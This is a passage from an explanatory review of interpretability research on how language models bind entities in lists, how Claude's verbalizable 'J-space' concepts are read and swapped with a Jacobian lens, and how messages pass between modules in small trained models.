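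When two signals pointed to the same group, the model consistently gave the item from that group. In an ordinary prompt all the signals agree, which may be why a model that tracks position imprecisely can still answer questions about the middle of a list. In another variant, the donor's question or answer contained a word missing from the recipient, so the lexical or reflexive signal had no match. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the patched group.

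To describe the mixture, Gur-Arieh and colleagues followed a method from Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, which joins several simple causal models into one whose structure can vary with the input. Their combined model gives the item in group i the score

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}

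Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P, and its width σ changes with i_P, so it can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. The expression 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the lexical group and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way. The weights w come from fitting the formula to data.

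In the four-pair example, i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. "Jam" gets the peak value of the bell curve. "Ale" and "pie" each get a lower value from the curve, plus the lexical weight for "ale" and the reflexive weight for "pie". "Tea" gets only a value from the curve's tail. The formula adds the terms, so it leaves out how neighbouring signals strengthen or weaken one another.

### What 95 percent agreement means

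The combined model's probability distributions are on average 95 percent similar to the language model's, which doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95 percent of answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 patches on Gemma 2 (2B) in the music task for each of the 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R. They converted the logits of the 20 candidate items into probabilities and averaged these over the patches. They fitted the formula to 70 percent of the combinations and tested it on another 15 percent.

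If p is the measured distribution, q the predicted one and m their average, the similarity is

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) − ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

It is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. The table shows the scores for the full formula, versions with one term removed, and two simpler predictions.

| Prediction | Answer is first in its group | Answer is in the middle | Answer is last |
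|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Only the exact patched position | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Same probability for all 20 groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The prevailing view is that the model retrieves whatever is at the patched position. Predictions based on this view score worse on average than predictions that assume nothing, partly because the measure gives overconfident predictions low scores. For example, a prediction that puts all its probability on one item scores 0.39 if the model gives that item a probability of 20 percent. Yet removing position does more damage overall than removing any other signal. Models rely on position, and the prevailing view is wrong mainly in treating it as exact and as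 the only signal.

The score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks, because assuming nothing scores about 0.5, but it is still far higher than the alternatives. Scores for Qwen 2.5 (7B) and for a second task about sports were between 0.92 and 0.95. Each score is an average over 150 patches, so it could be the same whether the model weighed both position and the lexical signal on every prompt or followed position on half the prompts and the lexical signal on the other half. The score supports the claim that all three signals influence the model's answers, but it doesn't show how much each one contributes in a single run.

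### Is it a pointer or the answer?

The original patches do not show whether the reflexive mechanism exists. In the four-pair example, this mechanism would produce "pie" after the patch, but so would a model that had already retrieved its answer in the donor run.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the donor so that its answer did not occur in the recipient. For example, the donor might include "Ann loves cod", while nobody in the recipient loves cod. If the patched state already holds the answer, the model should output "cod". If it holds a pointer, the model should fail to find "cod" in the recipient and output something else. They ran this test on Gemma 2 (2B) with questions about the first item in a group, where the reflexive signal is strongest. The model did not output the donor's answer.

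The researchers tested whether the state held the answer but the model suppressed it because it was missing from the text. They repeated the patch one layer later, after retrieval had begun. The model then gave the donor's answer, so later steps do not suppress every absent word. They also used donor answers that occurred in the recipient, but blocked the last token from attending to them. Patching before retrieval then did not produce the donor's answer, but patching one layer later still did.

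This control would miss a check that happens entirely within the one layer between the two patches. But if the model has to find a word in the text before outputting it, the state is working much like a pointer anyway. The pointer must also contain something that identifies the word. In the example, "pie" is in the donor's second group and the recipient's third, so a pointer to a place in the list would have led to "jam".

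Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, separated the address from the answer in another way. In their recipient, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The contents of R and S are then swapped, and the model must say what R contains. The answer, the sock, is second in the list. They copied only the attention weights of one group of heads in Gemma 2 (9B) from a donor whose answer was first in its list. The logit of "rabbit", the first object in the recipient, rose by 6.79. When the donor had different objects in the same arrangement, and "egg" as its answer, the logit of "egg" rose by only 0.26. The second result is unsurprising, since attention weights contain no words, but the first shows that these heads help select where the model reads from. The model seems to leave the original list unchanged and work out the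 effect of the swap when it reaches the question.

### Why short lists showed only one mechanism

Earlier researchers had good evidence for a single mechanism. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) worked mainly with two pairs, such as Alice with France and Bob with Thailand. They found that LLaMA (30B) marks a name and its country with the same abstract label, which they call a binding ID. The model adds one vector to the name's state and a corresponding vector to the country's. When they swapped the countries' vectors, the model swapped its answers, and accuracy fell from at least 99 percent to at most 3 percent. When they swapped the names' vectors as well, accuracy returned to at least 97 percent. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect. Moving the tokens also changed little, so the IDs aren't just token positions.

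Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, linked binding to order. They used lists of seven objects in boxes and shifted the model's internal state for the first box step by step along a direction that encodes order. With the list coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, the model's answer started as "coffee" and over four steps became "stone", "map", "map" again and then "string", skipping "coat". One would expect errors like this if the model doesn't sharply distinguish neighbouring positions.

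A list of two has no middle, so the positional mechanism can work on its own. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the list length from 3 to 20, the mechanism remained strong at both ends but weakened in the middle as the list grew. The two-pair studies also asked only for the last item in a group, where the reflexive mechanism contributes least.

The choice of patches could hide the lexical mechanism as well. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two characters fill containers with drinks. In one recipient, the first character pours beer and the second pours coffee, and the answer is "coffee". The donor reverses the order of the characters and gives them new drinks, so the answer, "tea", comes first. After a patch in the middle layers of Llama 3 (70B), the model said "beer", the first drink in the recipient. This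 is strong evidence for the positional mechanism, but only a positional signal could have led the model to a new answer. The question is about the same character in both stories, so a lexical signal would have produced "coffee", the same answer as without a patch. The reflexive signal would have pointed to "tea", which isn't in the recipient.

Later work suggests that order can have more than one dimension. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts that give several facts about each person, such as a birthplace and a current home. They found that the model's states formed a rough grid, with one direction for the order of the people and another for the order of the relations. Shifting a state along either direction raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Because they worded their questions so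 that the model couldn't answer by matching phrases from the text, their results provide little evidence about how much the lexical mechanism would otherwise contribute.

### Perfect scores by position

A model that relies on position alone can answer perfectly until the lists get longer than those it was trained on. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, trained a small transformer on prompts such as "red circle, green triangle; the circle is item A, the triangle is item B", followed by a question about which item is red. The shape links the colour to the item. The model was always right with up to eight objects, as in training, but its accuracy averaged 37.2 percent with more than eight.

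Patches like those Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed showed that the model relied almost entirely on position. It found where "red" appeared in the first list and, separately, where each shape named in the second list had appeared in the first. It then chose the item whose position matched that of "red", without combining "red" and "circle" into one representation.

Buzeta and colleagues then trained the same model on pictures of the objects, where order no longer helped, and later on a mixture of pictures and text. It still never saw more than eight objects in training. The model now matched by content, which is the same as the lexical mechanism, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5 percent. Picture training also changes other things, including the range of token positions a model sees. That wider range probably accounts for part of the gain, because a text-only model trained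 with extra filler tokens reached 57.5 percent while still relying mainly on position.

The nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied all date from 2024, and newer ones may bind differently. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested sentences such as "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", where the model doesn't learn what both people are acting on until the last word. Open models answered questions about such sentences at close to chance, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could handle them. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these newer models have developed more sophisticated ways of binding, but they inferred this from the models' answers without tracing the internal mechanism.

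## How Claude uses one fact through two internal routes

In experiments on Anthropic's model Claude, one fact reached different tasks by different routes. This differs from looking up a name in a list, where several signals contribute to a single answer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in part of its internal state. Claude then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue it.

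Their explanation draws on global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and makes a small amount of information available to all of them. They propose that Claude similarly has a small set of active concepts that it could put into words and that many parts of the network can use. For some tasks, Claude uses a fact from this set, while for others it uses the same fact in another form.

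### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find these concepts. For each token in the vocabulary, it finds the direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

Suppose we change the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final residual stream at position t and at later positions t′. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each output number shifts per unit of change in each input number. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text:

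J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all samples

Multiplying a state by J_ℓ estimates the state's typical effect on the end of the network. The unembedding matrix W then turns the result into a probability for each token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is a rescaling step, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. J_ℓ accounts for the different format of the middle layers. Without it, the formula is the logit lens.

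The averaging separates a concept from its use in one text. In a question about the capital of France, a state that represents France raises the score of "Paris". Most texts don't contain such a question, so averaging over many texts should weaken the link to "Paris" more than the tendency to produce "France". In tests with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found the intermediates more reliably than the logit lens, although the margin was modest on multi-hop questions. The J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network and show the next token in the last few layers, so the experiments focus on the layers in between.

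Each token has its own direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of all states formed by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Without a limit on their number, the vectors could form almost any state, because the vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. In Claude, the J-space accounts for at most 10 percent of the variation in the residual stream.

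To test whether the model uses a concept that the lens shows, the researchers exchange it for another. They put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and calculate how much of each the state contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. They then swap the two amounts, written σ(c), and put the result back:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The coordinate swap exchanges the amounts of two J-lens vectors in a state. For example, a state with 3 units of "Spanish" and 0.2 units of "French" ends up with 0.2 units of "Spanish" and 3 of "French". Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. Because the swap doesn't use a donor run, it can't carry over other information from one, but it can still carry over anything the J-lens vectors themselves contain.

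### Four tasks that depend on Spanish

In the main experiment with Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage that never named its language and four kinds of task that all depend on the language. For the task of detecting a change of language, they inserted a French sentence into the passage.

| Task | Normal output | Output after swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
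| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages | Yes | Yes |
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language: name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Use the language: give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Use the language: give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |

Across eight passages, the answers about the language changed with the swap in almost every trial, while continuation and detection hardly changed. Yet the J-lens showed the name of the language about equally often in all four kinds of task, so a researcher who only read the internal states would have concluded that Claude used it in all four. Unlike the quotient in the arithmetic models, this readable value affects the output in some tasks.

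As in a separating test, the answer "Victor Hugo" is good evidence that Claude computes with the swapped language, because nothing in the passage or the question points to Hugo. The unchanged outputs are harder to interpret because the researchers made the swap at the question's tokens, not the passage's, so Claude could still pick up the language from the passage. To detect the foreign sentence, it may only need to notice that neighbouring sentences differ, without identifying either language. The experiment shows that these tasks don't depend on the word "Spanish" in the J-space at the question, but not which internal information Claude uses instead.

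### A count that appears when a question needs it

In the second experiment, the number of characters in a line appeared in the J-space only when a question required it. To continue a text whose lines are roughly equal in length, a model has to track how many characters the current line contains so that it breaks the line in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude such passages with one of three tasks: continue the text, say how many characters a line has, or give the first letter of that number when written as a word.

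In one example, Claude continued the text and broke the line at about the right column, but the J-lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When asked for the count, Claude answered "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions. When asked for the first letter of that number, Claude answered "F", for "forty-six", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although Claude never had to write a number.

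The researchers then exchanged every number in the forties for the corresponding number in the sixties, at every position. The stated count changed from 46 to 65, close to the 66 that an exact exchange would give. The letter changed from "F" to "S", as it should for a number in the sixties. The line break stayed where it was. The results were similar across eleven passages.

The unchanged line break is weak evidence by itself, because the J-lens had shown no numbers there to exchange. Stronger evidence is that Claude breaks lines correctly while the J-lens shows no count. The lens can read the count in the same passage when the question requires it. So Claude has the count in some other form and produces the readable form when needed.

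The same thing happened with grammar. When asked for the next word of a passage, Claude gave a suitable adjective, but "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. It did appear when Claude was asked for the next word's part of speech.

### From spider to ant

The J-space also holds intermediate steps in two-hop questions. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude has to identify the spider and then recall that it has eight legs. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the J-space makes Claude answer "6".

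Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on 50 two-hop questions, each time choosing a random replacement of the same kind. The answer that fits the replacement became the model's first choice 54 percent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models they tested, and 70 percent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These effects are much clearer than the modest ones from earlier patches on smaller models. A swap also worked across languages. Claude normally gives the Chinese character for "big" as the opposite of "small", and the English word "big" appears in the J-lens before it answers. Exchanging "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" made Claude write the Chinese character for "long".

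A swap might succeed for the wrong reason if the J-lens vector for "ant" contains a little of "6", because the swap would then insert part of the answer along with the animal. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly, "8" for "6", and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. If the intermediate swap, the one that changes the animal, depended on a hidden "6", both should work at the same depth. Instead, the intermediate swap took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network.

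Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their replies as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In his reply, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, discusses another explanation. A model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might add a general "Frenchness" to the request for a capital and arrive at "Paris" without first identifying France. This shortcut resembles the single offset that Khandelwal and Pavlick suggested for questions without a visible intermediate. Nanda thinks the explanation is unlikely here because "France" and "Paris" would then share the same Frenchness, so swapping either should work about equally well. In the middle layers, swapping the intermediate works much better than swapping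 the answer.

The comparison of depths covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, so it excludes the 30 percent of questions on which the swap failed in Sonnet 4.5. Claude may answer some of those through a direct link that skips the intermediate, or the J-lens vector may be a poor match for the model's own representation.

### How much of the effect passes through the J-space

The J-lens vectors are a small part of Claude's state, so the same intermediate might also affect the answer through the rest of the state. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues first found a direction for each intermediate without using the J-lens. For China, they averaged Claude's states over prompts that hinted at China in different ways and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split this direction into a J-space part, which held roughly 10 to 15 percent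 of its variance, and a remainder. On 90 two-hop questions, they swapped one part at a time.

| What the researchers exchanged | Questions on which the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| The J-space part of the independent direction | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its normal value | 6% |

The J-space part had more than twice the effect of the remainder, even though it was much smaller. In the last test, the researchers kept the new intermediate out of the J-space in later layers. This removed most of the remainder's effect, so they conclude that the remainder had worked mainly by changing the J-space in those layers.

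That conclusion is plausible, but holding the J-space at its normal value in the last test both blocks a path and keeps the original intermediate there, where it continues to support the original answer. A second route through the remainder would have to outweigh that support to change the model's first choice. The 6 percent therefore shows that such a route rarely outweighs an intact J-space. The route could still contribute to the answer in an ordinary run, when the J-space and the remainder support the same answer.

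A single calculation can use both kinds of processing. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. In Sonnet 4.5, replacing 21 with 63 makes the model favour 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 makes it favour 70, which is 63 + 7. A simple push towards 63 can't explain both results, so the later steps operate on whichever number is in that place. Swapping "doubled" for "tripled" also gives 70, since 21 × 3 + 7 = 70. Replacing the 4 or the 17 has almost no effect, so Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first addition happens outside the J-space and only its result enters.

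### When a swap fails

To test how widely tasks share a concept, researchers replaced Claude's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The answers became "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic argues that the swap would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question. That follows only if the copies lie along different directions, because the researchers applied the swap at every token position and so would also have changed separate copies that lie along the same direction. The result is still substantial, because it shows that Claude uses a common format for the country across different questions.

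The full test was less successful than this example. It covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each. The expected answer became the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, the swap succeeded in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words.

Swaps tended to fail where the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand. Gurnee and colleagues give two possible reasons for the failures with numbers. Claude may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, which would be evidence for another route. Or it may represent them in a way that the vectors for number tokens don't capture, which would be a fault of the tool. A failed swap alone can't show which explanation is right.

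The J-lens misses some concepts because it has vectors only for single tokens, so "photosynthesis" shows up as the fragment "phot". The researchers therefore built vectors for whole words from Claude's states just before it would say them. When they used these vectors to replace Tchaikovsky with Beethoven in a question about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude's answer changed from Russian to German. The same swap had failed with J-lens vectors for the first fragment of each name. So at least some failed swaps are due to the J-lens, not to Claude taking a different route.

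### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Each swap tests one concept. To see which abilities depend on the J-space more generally, Gurnee and colleagues removed its strongest contents while Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on fourteen tasks. At each token position, they removed the state's component along each of the ten most active J-lens vectors. They left in place any vector for one of the ten most likely next tokens in a normal run, to avoid simply deleting the word Claude was about to say. They used three strengths of ablation, which differed in how many layers they covered.

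| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even at full strength | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether sentences are acceptable English |
| Scores fall well below those of the intact Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, translating, writing sonnets |
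| Depends on whether Claude writes out its steps | Mathematical word problems, with written steps and without |

Two-hop accuracy fell almost to zero at full strength, but Claude's next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less. General damage is therefore an unlikely explanation for the drop in accuracy.

The word problems were the same in both conditions, but the ablation hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that when Claude writes down an intermediate result, it doesn't have to hold that result in the J-space. Claude can read the result from the text at later tokens. The comparison suggests that the written and silent calculations depend on different internal states, though how far a model relies on the steps it writes is a separate question.

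The researchers describe the tasks whose scores held up as automatic and those whose scores fell as flexible. The boundary isn't obvious, since trivia questions and multiple-choice exam questions both call for stored facts, yet only the trivia scores collapsed. In all five tasks that held up, Claude could choose from a set of options or copy from the text, while in most of the others it had to produce its own answer. The form of the answer may therefore explain some of the difference.

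Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting of tasks isn't always intuitive, and suggest that one could define a task as automatic if it doesn't need the J-space. Automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition. The claim would be more informative if they could sort new tasks in advance and then predict the results, but they write that they have no way to do this for an arbitrary task. The experiments with passages partly avoid this problem because the text stays the same and only the question changes, but they are small, with eight passages for language and eleven for line length.

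### Replies and replications

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, see a close parallel between Claude's two routes and the way people divide work between deliberate and automatic processes. They also point out an important difference: their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the J-space consists of directions in the same units that carry everything else. The two routes therefore don't correspond to separate parts of the network.

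They proposed further tests, including one that compares naming a concept with deliberately avoiding it. Gurnee and colleagues ran that test with 63 descriptions that each hint at a concept, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. In that example, Claude had to name either the country or a different one. When "France" was removed from the J-space in the early part of the middle layers, Claude could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it should have avoided it. Removing "France" from the later part made Claude less likely to say it in both tasks.

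A single J-space route may not fully explain this result. The two tasks need the same concept at different depths. Claude can still name France after the early ablation, so the later layers must recover the country from information that remains.

Another of their suggestions led to a test of memory, using sequences where the first word determines the last, such as "violin" and "river". Preliminary results show that ablating the J-space impairs the prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

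Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, accept in the same commentary that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and use in reasoning. They are less sure that these form one connected system. Each representation might become available and affect later computation through its own mechanism. The J-lens would still pick out all of them, because it selects for influence on future words. In that case, "the J-space route" could be many routes whose intermediates share a format.

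Nanda reports in the commentary that a replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 (27B) confirmed the core claims, so the effect isn't limited to Claude. Nanda is convinced that models store intermediate variables in a space like this, but is less convinced by the more detailed claims about its properties. The J-lens only approximates this space, and removing a J-lens vector may remove only a fraction of the concept, which matters most when an ablation has no effect.

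Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, extended the experiments to models that run the same layers several times. Ouro (2.6B) runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn has a core of four layers that they ran sixteen times. Both models have concepts that researchers can read with a J-lens and change to steer the answer, and both use them selectively, as Claude does. Ouro rebuilds these concepts on every pass, so a change lasts only if the researchers repeat it on all the remaining passes. In Huginn the concepts persist across passes, but a change works only within about two passes of the point where the lens takes its reading.

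Two of their findings show how negative results can mislead. A lens aimed at Ouro's final state showed only punctuation during the first three passes, as though the model had no concepts there, but lenses aimed at the end of each pass revealed meaningful concepts from the second pass on. In one experiment, removing a single direction had no effect, but removing ten did. The swap of "Spanish" for "French" exchanged only one pair of directions, so Claude's unchanged continuation might still depend on other J-space vectors related to Spanish. Exchanging a larger group of these vectors, in the passage as well as the question, would test this directly.

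## Whether a message between modules carries the answer or a part of it

Every part of Claude reads from and writes to the same residual stream, so a concept in the J-space can reach later layers along many paths. He and Wu instead built small language models from separate modules that share one channel, so they could follow everything that passes between the modules. The holder module has records of who holds each object, and the location module has records of where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the model needs one record from each module.

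The modules could divide this work in two ways. In recombination, the holder module sends a name, such as Jeff, and the location module looks up where Jeff is. In relay, the holder module sends the finished answer, "room", and the location module only passes it on. Relay is possible if the holder module can also access the location records, either directly or through an earlier message.

### Why ordinary tests give the same result for both

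Accuracy doesn't distinguish the two routes, because both produce the answer "room". Cutting the channel doesn't distinguish them either, because the location module then receives neither the name nor the answer, and the model fails whichever route it was using.

An ordinary patch is as ambiguous here as it was for the Eiffel Tower question. In one example, the recipient input puts Jeff in the room with the football and Bill in the hospital. The donor input differs only in giving the football to Bill. To apply the patch, He and Wu copy the holder module's message from the donor run into the recipient run. The answer becomes "hospital" whether the message contains that word or only Bill's name, which the location module then uses to look up where he is.

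For a separating test, the donor must also put Bill somewhere else, such as the kitchen.

| What the location module does with the message | Answer if the donor's Bill is in the hospital | Answer if the donor's Bill is in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | room | room |
| Passes on the donor's answer (relay) | hospital | kitchen |
| Looks up the name in its own records (recombination) | hospital | hospital |

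With the second donor, "hospital" is a hybrid answer. It combines the holder from the donor with that holder's location from the recipient, and it is wrong for both inputs.

### Split memories and four rounds

He and Wu's main model has 6.9 million parameters. Each input describes four objects, four people and four places in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff." The model encodes each sentence separately, so facts can't mix before they reach the modules. Besides the holder module and the location module, the model has two modules without records, which only compete for space in the channel.

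The model runs four rounds, numbered 0 to 3, for every token of its answer. In each round, the holder and location modules form queries from the question, their own state and the latest broadcast, and use these queries to retrieve records from their own memories. Each module e then writes a packet p, and the channel carries a weighted mixture of the packets to all modules in the next round:

bᵣ₊₁ = Σₑ πₑ,ᵣ pₑ,ᵣ

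The model learns the weights π. A packet that the holder module writes in round 2 can therefore change what the location module looks up in round 3, its last lookup before it answers. Nothing reads the packets from round 3, so transplanting one changed no outputs.

The component that chooses the output words receives the question, the answer so far, and the location module's final state and last retrieved words. It has no direct access to the channel, so a message can affect the answer only through the location module. He and Wu decided which records each module could read and which module would answer each type of question. They trained the model on final answers alone, so it had to learn what to send and how to use the messages.

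### Calibration on known routes

A test like this is hard to check on an ordinary language model because nobody knows which route the model uses. *InterpBench* (2024) gives the same reason for evaluating interpretability methods on transformers that implement a known algorithm.

He and Wu trained four small reference networks, two relay networks and two recombination networks. In the relay networks, the component that produces the answer receives only the holder module's message, so the holder module must compute the location itself. In the recombination networks, the holder module sends information about the person, and the location module uses its own records. All four networks answered every test question correctly but did badly when the channel was cut. After the transplant, in all 1,024 cases, both relay networks gave the donor's answer and both recombination networks gave the hybrid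 answer.

The architecture nearly guarantees this result, because a relay network has only the donor's message to work with. The calibration is therefore an easy case, though it does show that the procedure can register both outcomes.

A harder check used 16 models in which training had determined how the modules divided the work. He and Wu changed one module's records at a time while each model ran, and noted which change the answer followed. They applied both this method and the transplant to models labelled with random codes, so that they did not know which model was which. The two methods agreed on all 16, but every model turned out to recombine, so the comparison could only have revealed cases where a method mistook recombination for relay.

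### The message as a search key

The four main models correctly answered 98 percent of the held-out questions that need both kinds of record. In half of these questions, which run from a place to an object instead of the reverse, the modules swap roles. Cutting the channel lowered accuracy by 69 to 78 percentage points on two-record questions but by at most 2.3 points on one-record questions. With the channel cut, the models got 21 to 27 percent of the two-record questions right, while an ideal guesser with only the answering module's records would get 46 to 53 percent. The models had therefore come to rely on the channel more than the design required.

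In a normal run, the models gave the hybrid answer by mistake in 0.4 percent of 2,048 cases. After He and Wu transplanted a single packet, the models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2 percent of cases, the donor's answer in 1.0 percent, and the original answer in 0.7 percent.

He and Wu then tested whether the packet changes the answer by redirecting the location module's lookup from Jeff to Bill or by acting on the module's state directly. They left the transplanted packet in place but restored the location module's final queries to their values from the normal run. This restored the original output in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Random changes of the same size to the queries left 93 to 97 percent of the transplant's effect intact.

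Restoration alone doesn't show whether the new queries are enough, because the effect might also require the new packet. So He and Wu also kept the normal packet and installed only the queries that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the transplant's output in 2,047 cases. In another test, a third person, Cara, held the football in the donor. Installing the resulting queries gave Cara's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 in normal runs. The packet evidently determines whose record the location module finds.

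The design may have pushed the models towards this route, because the holder module in the main models can't read the location records, which makes relay difficult. He and Wu therefore trained four more models in which the module that sends the message can read both sets of records and could work out the answer alone. These models still gave the hybrid answer in 97 percent of cases.

### Two models that differ only in their training data

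Relay appeared when He and Wu changed the training data. They trained two models with the same architecture, starting weights and order of examples. In both, the sending module could read all the records. For one model, they randomly reassigned the answering module's records in every two-record training question while the sending module kept the correct ones, so only the sending module could work out the answer. The other model trained on intact records.

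With intact records at test time, both models answered at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both failed with the channel cut. In both models, an ordinary patch always changed the output to the donor's answer. After the separating transplant, the first model gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, while the second gave the hybrid answer in all 512.

Changing one module's copy of the records at test time confirmed the difference. The first model's answer followed changes to the sending module's copy in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and never followed changes to the answering module's copy. The second model's answer followed changes to the answering module's copy every time and never followed changes to the sending module's. The two models give the same answers only when both modules have the same records.

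Much weaker training pressure was enough to produce relay. He and Wu trained four models with random records in only a quarter of the two-record training questions, and the models gave the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases. This is plausibly because a finished answer from the sending module was always right, while a lookup by the answering module was right only when its records were intact.

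A model can also have specialised modules, competition for a shared channel and a broadcast to every module without the modules using what they receive. In a third design, a single module reads all the records, and the component that chooses the output words can read the channel. Two such models answered all 8,192 of their held-out questions about short stories. He and Wu replaced the broadcast to the modules with one from a donor in all four rounds, and none of 2,048 outputs changed. The module that reads the records was chaining its own lookups.

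### When a second route can take over

In the main models, the channel is the only connection between modules, so cutting it has a clear effect. He and Wu then added a second connection, which adds a learned transformation of each reading module's state to the other module's input in the next round. When training didn't force the models to use this connection, they hardly used it. He and Wu therefore trained two dual-route models with the channel set to zero in half of the training examples, so that the models sometimes had to rely on the second connection alone.

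The table shows how many of 512 questions these models answered correctly under different ablations.

| Ablation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Channel set to zero | 342 | 357 |
| Second route set to zero | 363 | 366 |
| Both set to zero | 120 | 147 |
| Channel filled with broadcasts from an unrelated input | 268 | 279 |

With the channel set to zero, the first model gets 22 fewer answers right and the second gets 6 fewer. With the second route set to zero, the first model gets one fewer right and the second gets three more. With both set to zero, the first gets 244 fewer right and the second 216 fewer. A researcher who ablated only one route at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that neither matters much.

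The transplant shows that the models use the channel. Replacing one packet, with the second route untouched, moved 76 answers to the hybrid in the first model and 134 in the second. Random packet changes of the same size moved 3 and 2. For 305 of the 309 outputs that the transplant changed, the original queries undid the change and the new queries alone reproduced it.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If one rock is taken away, the bottle still breaks, just as a model would still answer "Paris" if one of two sufficient routes to that answer were disrupted. Mueller calls this overdetermination and distinguishes it from preemption, where one cause acts first and the other would act only if the first failed. Backup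 components in language models are a case of preemption.

The dual-route models are closer to overdetermination. Both routes contribute while both are working, although their shares may differ from question to question. Changing the content of the second route alone over several rounds, while the channel worked normally, moved 171 and 123 answers to the hybrid. This change should have had little effect if the second route contributed only when the channel failed. The same kind of change to the channel alone moved 158 and 211 answers.

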